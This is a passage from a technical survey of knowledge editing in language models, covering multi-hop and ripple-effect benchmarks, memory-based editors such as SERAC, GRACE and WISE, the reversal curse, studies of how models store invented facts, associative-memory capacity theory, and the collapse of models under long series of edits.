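Part of the difficulty existed before any edit, since the unedited model could recall every fact in these chains but combined them correctly less than half the time. Even the 40.5% may overstate how often it combined facts. Some training text probably called Carrie Johnson the prime minister's wife, and a model could repeat that without combining any facts. It couldn't answer a chain with an invented link this way, because no text gives the answer.

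The gap was even wider for real changes. After ROME and MEMIT edits, the model gave the new fact every time but the right multi-hop answer only 0.3% of the time. Results on the main set were similar with a second model, Vicuna-7B.

### RippleEdits: six kinds of consequence

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested more kinds of consequence, including whether facts that should stay the same do so after an edit. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

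| Criterion | What the test asks for | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | A sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Now includes Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now includes Carminowe |
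| Preservation | Another sibling of Prince | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

The researchers wrote sentence templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, then generated the questions from Wikidata. The result, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 questions each. Half of the edits add recent facts, and the other half insert falsehoods about random or popular subjects. Whether a model should draw all of these consequences is a separate dispute.

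Cohen and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, and MEMIT and MEND on some of these. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy was only 38% to 66%. Accuracy was at least 87% on questions that used another name for the subject. On logical generalization, ROME in GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, which have more connected facts to update.

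In at least 68% of the failures that the researchers read, the edited model declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant, rather than giving the old answer. The edits had disturbed the related facts without updating them.

### Why recalled facts fail to combine

ROME's key comes from the subject's name. If the edited fact is the second hop, the question doesn't contain that name. For example, it might refer to Prince only as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", so the key might never appear. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores edits to the first and second hop separately. But the missing name cannot fully explain ROME's failures on two-hop questions, because on RippleEdits, ROME in GPT-2 XL scored 37.9% when the edited fact came first and 37.7% when it came second.

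*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) offers an explanation of why consequences may not follow when the first hop is edited. The edited models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, and the original models recalled 86% to 91% of the second hops, but the edited models did not combine the two. Copying the model's own internal representation of the linking entity (Sunak, in the earlier example) into the middle layers largely restored the second hop, while copying it into late layers did not. An edit can evidently make "Sunak" the next word without supplying a representation of Sunak in the layers where the model looks up his wife.

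More training examples may not solve this. CaKE, an editor that trains on reasoning examples, scored between 0.27 and 0.34 on 213 questions whose answer was never the object written by the edit. Plain fine-tuning on rewordings scored about the same.

### The reversal curse

ROME edits work in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same limit in ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B.

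The training data contained 30 facts about fictitious people for each direction, name first or description first, and each fact was written in 30 ways. After training on sentences that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest GPT-3 named the right person for 96.7% of descriptions. Given the name, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when given a description, so it had not even partly learned the reverse.

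The result was less extreme for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained.

The same models easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, but training on "A is B" does not teach them "B is A". What they learn depends on what they are trained to predict. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and with its words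 reversed, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

Editing methods can add the reverse of a fact in a similar way. Guo and colleagues edited models that fill in hidden words, writing in one association from subject to object and another from object to subject. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. Published editing methods for ordinary models raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

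### SERAC: a memory and a second model

Two methods that keep edits outside the weights predate these tests. SERAC comes from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. It works in four steps:

1. Store each edit as text, for example "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson".
2. When a question arrives, a scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit affects the answer.
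3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second model reads that edit together with the question and answers.
4. Otherwise the original model answers as usual.

When ten edits were made at once to a T5 model, SERAC succeeded on 91.3% of the questions that an edit should affect, compared with 47.8% for MEND. The test included questions such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" Most mistakes came from the classifier, which recognized 85.5% of the harder questions, while the small model could answer 98.7% of them.

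An edit takes only about 3 kilobytes, but the memory grows with every edit, and both added networks must be trained on example edits. SERAC's design also limits its coverage of longer chains. The small model would have to supply the name of Sunak's wife itself, and it cannot combine two edits because it receives only one at a time.

### GRACE: stored activations with a radius

GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, introduced, adds a table to one layer. Each entry has a key k (the activation that entered the layer when the model made the mistake), a value v trained to produce the right answer, and a radius ε. For a new activation h, the layer finds the nearest key and returns

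v if ‖h − k‖ < ε, and its normal output otherwise

If a new edit is far from all existing keys, GRACE adds an entry. If it is close to a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the nearby key has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. This way, 1,000 edits to a small T5 model needed only 137 keys. An engineer can undo an edit by removing its entry. The edited model took 1.32 times as long to answer.

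A larger radius in GRACE applies an edit to more rewordings of a question, but also to more unrelated questions. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that a GRACE edit does not update other facts that follow from it. For example, changing the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

### WISE: a side memory with routing

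Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer and train only the copy, W′. For each input, the model computes

score = ‖a(W′ − W)‖

where a is the vector of the layer's neuron activations. Training pushes the score up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. The model uses W′ if the score exceeds the lowest score of any edit, and W otherwise.

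To reduce conflicts, WISE divides the edits into groups and trains a separate copy of the matrix on each, changing only a random subset of the weights. It then combines the copies with TIES, the merging method from the previous section. The table compares three methods after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, in batches | 69% | 65% | 62% |
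| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |

WISE gives up some efficacy to cover far more rewordings, and it increases the number of weights by 0.64% and the running time by about 3%. At 3,000 edits, a version with several side memories averaged 0.73 across the three measures, compared with 0.82 when the researchers always chose the right memory for it, so much of the loss came from choosing the wrong memory.

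Li, Xu and Xu (2026) also found in *ALOE* that GRACE had trouble with rewordings, in tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their own editor places a trained gate for each edit inside an MLP layer. It kept locality at 98% or higher but covered only 22% to 47% of rewordings, because most did not open the gate. If rewordings rarely trigger an edit, questions about its distant consequences probably won't either.

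### Editing by prompt

The simplest way to edit a model's knowledge without changing its weights is to put the new fact in the prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which places an editing prompt before the question. Cohen and colleagues used a single sentence that began "Imagine that". On RippleEdits, this method scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME in LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX. LLaMA's remaining failures were also milder, since 71% were refusals to answer, compared with 45% after ROME edits.

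The method depends on a model that uses its prompt. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the retrieved edit to the original T5 model instead of SERAC's second model, success on the harder questions was only 27.8%.

An edit made by prompt lasts only while its text stays in the prompt, and it uses space and computation on every question. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tries to replace IKE's long prompt with a much shorter one that has the same effect. With thousands of edits, a system must also find the relevant ones, which is hard when the question does not name the edited subject.

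### Editing through written reasoning

Zhong and colleagues addressed that problem with MeLLo, which splits a question into smaller ones. To find the prime minister's spouse, the model first generates the question "Who is the prime minister?" and drafts an answer. A search program then finds the stored edit closest to that question. If the edit contradicts the draft, the model uses the edit instead. It then generates a question about that person's spouse.

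With the edits for one question in memory, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the main MQuAKE set, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.5% on the old facts. With the edits for 3,000 questions in memory, the score fell to 14.2%, still above MEMIT's 5.4%. The stronger GPT-3.5 scored 85.5% on the real changes with all 1,868 edits stored. Longer chains remained harder, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which also edits through written reasoning, reports that accuracy generally falls as the number of steps rises.

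Later methods train the model for this kind of reasoning. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, fine-tuned models on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They report 92% accuracy for edits stated in ordinary prose. Their results on MQuAKE are harder to interpret because they used its first 2,000 entries as training data.

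Prompts and weight edits can also work together. In *TASK Memory* (2026), written notes alone gave 69.0% accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions. Adding a weight edit raised this to 76.8% and cut the share of old answers from 6.5% to 3.0%.

### Models with separate memory layers

Some researchers build the updatable store into the model itself. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaces an MLP layer with a table of several million trained keys and values. For an input vector q, the layer picks the k keys that match it best and returns

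y = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ

where the weights s come from a softmax over the matches. All the other values stay out of the calculation, so changing one value affects few inputs.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught new facts to a model with memory layers by updating only the memory entries that those facts activated unusually strongly compared with pretraining text. The model's score on Natural Questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after full fine-tuning that taught the facts equally well and 71% after LoRA. The original method needs a model built with memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already pretrained models and also finds little forgetting.

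*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moves facts about named entities into an outside database during pretraining. The model learns to look them up, so people can change or delete an entry directly. This requires pretraining a new model, and the database covers only simple facts about entities.

An editing method can reduce forgetting without helping the model draw more consequences from an edit. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits vectors in a separate memory, and tests whether consequences follow by applying the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing editor, and it was the most accurate on chains of two, three and four facts. Each written step can activate the edited vectors for the fact it mentions, so the new fact becomes text that the next step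 can use.

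## From 2023: how models trained on invented facts store them

Nobody can say exactly how often a given fact appeared in a language model's pretraining text, or whether the test question and its answer also appeared there together. Since 2023, several groups have avoided this problem by inventing people or events and training models on texts about them. They know which of these invented facts each model was trained on, in what wording and how often.

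### Facts a model can recite but not retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers chose these at random, except the place of work, which depended on the employer. Each person's biography had six sentences, one per fact, each built from one of about 50 templates.

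They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Its training data included biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them.

When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. It correctly predicted the first token of a fact from the preceding text more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed on the questions.

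Varying the text solved the problem.

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's activations at several points in a biography. When each person had one biography, the classifier could identify the employer only at the word just before it, and its accuracy earlier in the text was about 2%. When each person had five varied biographies, it could identify all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

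The model trained on a single version had apparently learned that somebody with this name, birth date and university works for Meta. A question that gives only the name leaves out the rest. In editing researchers' terms, the key for the employer was the whole preceding text, not the person. Such a model can give the employer when it continues the biography but not when it is asked a question, so whether it "knows" the employer depends on the test.

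A model can learn to answer questions about a fact even if it has seen only one version of it. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training from the start also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even with one biography each.

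### Invented events in realistic documents

Template biographies are much more uniform than web text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a structured fact sheet for each. GPT-4o then turned each sheet into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without these documents.

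Researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Training on varied documents improved accuracy most, and leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference. Training on fact sheets, which simply listed the facts, helped least, although the models had memorized them almost completely. Researchers later used varied documents to update models.

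The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fact sheets, because there were far fewer of them and the model saw each one many more times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not separate the effects of repetition and format. When they left a third of the events out of training, accuracy on questions about those events also rose, almost as much as on questions about the rest. The model may have learned what answers in this fictional material tend to look like, so some of the improvement probably came from better guessing.

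### Two bits per weight

Invented facts also let researchers measure how much a model can store. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birth city chosen from 200 carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The biographies contain 47.6 bits per person, including one for the pronoun. The place of work adds no bits because the employer determines it.

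Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, computed the number of bits stored per weight as

R = N · (log₂ N₀ − L_name + log₂ S₀ − L_facts) / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of facts, and P the number of weights. L_name and L_facts measure, in bits, how poorly the model predicts a person's name and facts. If the model has learned nothing about the facts, L_facts equals log₂ S₀ and the facts add nothing to R. The formula does not include how well the model predicts the words in between.

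The models had 1 million to 500 million weights. When the training data presented each fact 1,000 times, usually in fresh wording, a model's capacity peaked at slightly more than 2 bits per weight and never exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak was about 1 bit per weight.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the calculation is

7 billion weights × 2 bits = 14 billion bits = 1.75 gigabytes

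At 47.6 bits per person, this is enough to store the facts about some 294 million invented people, not counting their names. If each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the model could store about half as much.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They put the length of these texts at 20.5 billion words, so the claim assumes that each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, but they did not measure this. They also extrapolated the 14 billion bits from models less than a tenth the size.

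Much of real training text contains no useful facts, and this can sharply reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. When every useful document started with the same special token, they stored half as much as without junk. A web address at the top of a page might work the same way.

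Models without MLP layers also reached about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, though after 100 exposures they stored at least a third less than complete models. Attention weights can therefore hold facts too, even if MLP layers learn them faster.

### Why another estimate is 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, chosen independently from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings had no patterns to learn, so a model could only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average amount memorized per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

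The 3.6-bit and 2-bit figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they hold, presents the first as a refinement of the second. For the 3.6-bit figure, Morris and colleagues counted every bit that a model needed to recite a string from its beginning. For the 2-bit figure, Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and facts. Their models also had to learn English sentences and link each fact to a name in any wording, so they stored more information than the 2 bits that the formula counts.

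If a closed model turned out to hold 14 billion bits of facts, the lower figure would imply that it has 7 billion weights, and the higher figure 3.9 billion. The lower figure is more suitable for facts in ordinary prose. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from prediction errors and used quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits, as a further test, although Morris and colleagues write that the figure came from quantization. Reducing each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits left 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

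### From the subject to the answer

The biography experiments suggest that a model can answer questions about a fact once it can retrieve the fact from the person's name alone. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers add information to the subject's representation, and attention later extracts the answer. They also examined what the vectors contain during this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

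The researchers converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. The tokens are associated with the subject but don't necessarily reflect facts about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

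When an attention layer made the right answer the top token in its own output, that answer was usually far down this ranking, at about place 1,000 on average. Attention therefore selects the answer rather than just copying the strongest association. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. This fits the finding that models without MLP layers can store facts.

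### Several partial routes to one answer

Geva and colleagues describe attention as picking out the one attribute the question asks for. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They measured how much each attention head raised the score of each possible answer, and how much of that increase came from the subject's tokens and from the relation's.

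For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also raise the scores of many countries.

Suppose the only candidates are Italy, Rome and Spain. The subject heads add 2 to the scores of Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of Italy and Spain. With the subject heads alone, Italy and Rome would get 47% each. Adding the relation heads' scores brings Italy to 79%, even though each group of heads adds as much to another candidate's score as to Italy's.

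Some subject heads add information even when it is irrelevant. For example, one raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from. The model can still answer correctly because the other contributions favour countries.

Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing gave little evidence of the fact. This fits additive recall, because strengthening one contribution may be enough to change the answer.

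### How a matrix stores more associations than it has dimensions

Part of the theory behind these results treats a weight matrix as an associative memory. To store n pairs of a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, add up their products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

If every key has length 1, looking up the first one gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + (k₂ · k₁)v₂ + … + (kₙ · k₁)vₙ

The first term is the wanted value and the others are interference. If all the keys are at right angles to each other, the interference is zero. But a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys, so a d × d matrix could store only d associations without interference.

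The limit is much higher if the output only has to resemble the right value more than any other. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix can store three associations. The three keys lie in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two, and the three values are arranged in the same way. Any two keys have an overlap of −0.5, so looking up the first gives v₁ − 0.5v₂ − 0.5v₃. The three values add up to zero, so this equals 1.5v₁. The right value gets a score of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.75.

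Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, and a matrix can store far more associations between them than if they had to be exactly at right angles. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that the number of associations a d-by-d matrix can store grows in proportion to d², its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, which is consistent with the results for models without MLP layers.

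Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out where interference begins to cause errors. The right value scores about 1. A wrong value's score is a sum of about n small random terms, each of size about 1/d. These partly cancel, leaving a typical score of √n/d. With n values to choose from, the highest wrong score is about √(2 log n) times the typical one, where log is the natural logarithm. It catches up with the right value when

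√(2n log n) / d ≈ 1, or d² ≈ 2n log n

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this threshold is exact in the limit of large d. Some matrix retrieves all n associations if d² is larger than 2n log n by any fixed percentage, and no matrix does if d² is smaller by any fixed percentage. The plain sum of products needs a larger d than the best matrix does. They prove that it works when d² exceeds 8n log n, and they reach the 2n log n threshold by correcting the associations it gets wrong.

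For d = 4,096, the width of the Llama-style model in the first section, the threshold is roughly 630,000 associations, about 150 times the number of dimensions. At that point the typical wrong score is only 0.19, but the highest of the 630,000 is close to 1. Beyond the threshold some lookups fail, though the right value may still rank near the top, and a later layer could then recover it.

Each of these associations picks one of 630,000 values, which takes about 19 bits, so the matrix stores about 0.7 bits per weight, compared with 2 in trained transformers. Transformers can adjust their keys and values during training, while the theory assumes both are random and fixed. Real keys aren't random, and similar subjects probably have similar keys, so interference should affect them sooner.

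### How facts arrive during training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 44 million weights as it learned invented biographies. They never repeated a text and tested each person's facts in wordings the model had not seen for that person.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was, so it could guess a plausible university but assigned the same probabilities to every person. Its performance then stopped improving for a time almost proportional to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

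The model was changing during the plateau, even though its scores were not. Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of an already trained model. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They conclude that the model builds the attention route from a name to its facts during this phase. Until the route exists, the training signal spreads over irrelevant words, and the MLP layers learn little about the person.

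Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau but slowed learning about the rarer people. Training on a small group first and then on everybody worked better than any fixed mixture. This may partly explain why celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, since frequent examples help a model build a mechanism that it can then use for other people.

As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. When fine-tuned on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed in the first few hundred steps, while it learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of performance but did not prevent the initial drop.

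The attention patterns stayed stable during this collapse, so the damage was probably in the MLP layers. A small network with one hidden layer and no attention behaved much the same way. These results fit the associative-memory account, in which writing new pairs into a matrix disturbs the old ones, and could explain the forgetting that Zhu and colleagues saw in BERT in 2020.

### Editing a model whose facts form a ring

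The disturbance is easier to see if the facts have a known shape. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) arranged 2,048 numbered entities in a ring, like the days of the week, in three different orders. The 24 relations covered one to four steps in either direction around each ring, such as "two steps clockwise in the first ring". The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, and its activations for the entities also formed a ring.

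Nishi and colleagues then used editing methods such as ROME to change single facts, such as which entity comes after entity 1. The edits also moved the activations for many other entities and sometimes destroyed the ring, which they call representation shattering. The model became worse at recalling other facts and at combining them. The further the new answer was from the old one along the ring, the greater the distortion. They saw similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. Shattering could help explain why the edited models in RippleEdits so often gave irrelevant answers to related questions, though the evidence so far mainly shows that distortion and worse performance occur together.

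Some change elsewhere in the ring may be appropriate. If Thursday came straight after Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would need new positions, which an edit to one fact doesn't specify. But Nishi and colleagues also saw heavy distortion when an edit corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly. Such a correction agrees with the rest of the ring, so no other entity needed to move.

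## From 2024: editing at scale and under realistic tests

Most of the scores so far come from edits made separately to fresh copies of a model, or together in one batch. But facts keep changing, so anyone maintaining a model would have to edit the same copy again and again. Research from 2024 onwards shows that this can destroy the model, and that even single edits work less well than the early scores suggested.

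### Gradual damage, then collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases of damage. At first, the model gradually forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses all coherence, and further edits no longer work.

The table shows the efficacy Ren and colleagues measured as they made more zsRE edits to the same copy of Llama 3.1 (8B).

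| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 50 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% |

The number of edits cannot be the whole explanation, because MEMIT can insert thousands of facts in a single batch. Making edits one after another also matters. For example, ROME's formula assumes that the weight matrix is still the best fit to its old keys and values, which is no longer true after the first edit.

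*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) counts a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeds 1,000. In each of the three models tested, some ROME edits from CounterFact caused a collapse after a single edit. The worst-affected models also did very badly on other tasks.

### AlphaEdit: changing only the directions that protected keys do not use

MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the second error altogether. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect. Adding a change Δ to the weight matrix W turns the layer's outputs for these keys into

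(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔK₀

The outputs stay the same if and only if ΔK₀ = 0, meaning every row of Δ is orthogonal to every protected key.

K₀ has 100,000 columns, so Fang and colleagues work with the much smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. Requiring ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0 is equivalent to requiring ΔK₀ = 0. If ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then ΔK₀K₀ᵀΔᵀ = 0. The diagonal of ΔK₀K₀ᵀΔᵀ contains the squared lengths of the rows of ΔK₀, so those rows must all be zero.

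Each eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the protected keys use that direction. AlphaEdit collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero in a matrix Û and computes

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps only the part of it that lies in unused directions. Any change of the form ΔP therefore leaves all the protected outputs alone. AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that minimizes

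‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term inserts the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the shortfall, the solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

To see the effect, take the earlier example in which W is the 2×2 identity matrix and the key (0.8, 0.6) should return (0, 1). Suppose that (1, 0) is a protected key. The only unused direction is (0, 1), so P reduces the edited key to (0, 0.6). Ignoring the two penalty terms, the smallest change that makes the edit exact is the shortfall (−0.8, 0.4) times (0, 0.6), divided by 0.36:

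ΔP = [[0, −1.33], [0, 0.67]]

This leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged and returns exactly (0, 1) for the edited key. But the change is 1.67 times as large as the unrestricted one, because it can act only on the 0.6 of the key that lies in the unused direction. If that part were only 0.1, the change would be ten times as large as the unrestricted one. Outputs for keys outside the protected set can also shift more. The output for (0, 1) shifts by (−1.33, 0.67), compared with (−0.48, 0.24) for the unrestricted change.

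In a real model, the protection is approximate. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero. The protected keys also come from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia triples, so other facts are protected only to the extent that their keys lie in the same directions as the sampled ones.

AlphaEdit still did much better than its predecessors on some models. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 (8B), in batches of 100, its efficacy was 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT. Its locality was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%, so the edits still damaged many neighbouring facts. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6%, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was better locality. Scores on six general language tasks held steady for 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues tried.

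### What happened when others ran AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan ran the published code and obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and locality on all three original models. Performance was also stable up to 3,000 edits. The table shows CounterFact efficacy for longer series of edits.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
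| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

This test only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-J's recovery is strange, because 5,000 further edits should not repair a collapsed model. GPT-J's scores on general tasks fell only gradually over the same range, so there may have been an error in the test at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan do not resolve this question.

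Llama 3 (8B) started with the highest scores on general tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, its score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 (out of 1) by 10,000 edits. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after the first 5,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous, was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. A long series of factual corrections can therefore also damage a model's safety training.

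Results on newer model families were uneven. AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5 (3B) but only 45.3% on Gemma 2 (2B) and 48.9% on Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's unusual arrangement of weight matrices caused its low score. But even before any edit, their Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability when the correct answer was "Paris". A working Phi-3 should do better, so their set-up may be at fault.

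The researchers also found that edited models with excellent scores could write incoherent text. When they replaced a faulty text-generation function, the output of the unedited models improved but that of the edited models did not. They could not tell whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the edits.

### QAEdit: asking the edited model a question

An edited model can score well and still write bad text because of how researchers usually test edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edited model gives the right answer when simply asked a question. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three established sets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They took the questions that a model got wrong, edited each right answer into its own fresh copy of the model, and asked again.

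Six editors succeeded in only 38.5% of cases on average in Llama 2 (7B), compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The new questions were not the main reason for the drop. When Yang and colleagues applied the same realistic test to older benchmarks, the average success rate across three models fell from 96% to 44% on zsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact.

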